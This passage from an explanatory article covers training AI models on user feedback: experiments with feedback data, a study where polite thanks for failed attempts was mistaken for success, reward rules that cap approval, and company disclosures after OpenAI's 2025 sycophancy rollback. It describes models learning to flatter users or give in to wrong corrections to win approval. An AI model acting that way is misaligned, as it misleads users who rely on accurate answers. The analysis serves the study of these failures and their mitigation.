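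Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations that contained feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. Training the same model on randomly chosen conversations raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7 but lowered its score on hard prompts to 13.4. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on hard prompts.

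Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish sincere feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Users' honest mistakes may cause a similar problem. If a model gives in whenever a user wrongly corrects it, this kind of training could teach it to give the wrong answer from the start.

### When users thank the assistant for failing

Politeness can also mislead a model that learns from written reactions. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful after reading the user's reaction.

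In a shopping task, one version of this reader mistook polite messages, such as a user thanking the assistant for trying, for signs of success. Three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with this version performed about as well as models trained on true outcomes. They then slowly got worse because they had too few examples to learn from, although most of those examples were still correct.

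In a customer service task, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the assistant had done what they asked. The reader understood their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Interpreting the feedback better can't solve this because the customers didn't know about the failures, so the company would have to check the database.

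Across 97 of the shopping runs, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.81). The models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate more bad examples. But the result supports discarding doubtful praise even if that leaves much less to train on.

### Limiting the reward for approval

A company can also leave the signal unchanged and limit how far the model is trained to maximize it. In the earlier example of the bad business plan, the frank response scored 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while the encouraging one scored 0.6 and 0.9.

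| Rule | Frank response | Encouraging response | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy plus 0.5 × approval | 0.95 | 1.05 | Encouraging |
| The same, but approval above 0.5 earns nothing extra | 0.95 | 0.85 | Frank |
| Highest approval among responses with accuracy of at least 0.7 | 0.3 | Rejected | Frank |

A cap on the reward for approval removes the incentive to make a well-liked response even more pleasing. It also discards useful information, since it treats a condolence letter that users find adequate the same as one they love. A minimum accuracy requirement rules out inaccurate responses however much users like them, but among the responses that pass, the most pleasing one earns the highest reward even if another is much more accurate.

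Companies can also keep user approval out of the reward and use it only to choose among a few finished responses, as Meta's character team does with thumbs ratings. But the model learns more slowly from users about what they know best, such as whether a reply was comforting.

All these rules depend on the accuracy score. If the reward model also overrates the encouraging response's accuracy at 0.8, that response wins under every rule in the table. Limits on approval therefore work best alongside expert review, which can show where the accuracy score is wrong. No published study seems to compare these rules on the same user ratings, so developers have to choose between them mostly by reasoning and from experience with other rewards.

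### What companies disclose

Companies' policies state what they may do or intend to do with feedback, while their research papers describe what they did in particular cases. Anthropic's policy is that it stores rated conversations and may train on them, but this doesn't establish how much a thumbs-up counts in training Claude. Meta has published weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts, but they come from an experiment, and Meta AI may not use them now. Cursor has published the values in a simplified version of its reward for code suggestions.

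In its first explanation after withdrawing its update in 2025, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't define long-term satisfaction there or say how it would measure it. Surveying users after they had acted on the assistant's advice would address the problem that Liang and colleagues identified, but counting return visits would not, since people may also return to an assistant because it flatters them.

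In the same statement, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and ways for users to steer ChatGPT during a conversation. These could help people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it could use the same controls to get more of it.

In its longer account, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These changes set a minimum standard that user approval can't override, which addresses the decision that went wrong in April 2025. How well this works depends on where OpenAI sets the standard and whether the tests detect subtle flattery.

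OpenAI also planned to let some users try new models early if they opted in. Volunteers who want to give feedback may describe problems in more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides, but they are even less typical of users than the people who press those buttons.

Neither account gives the weights of OpenAI's rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reduced the influence of thumbs after the failure.
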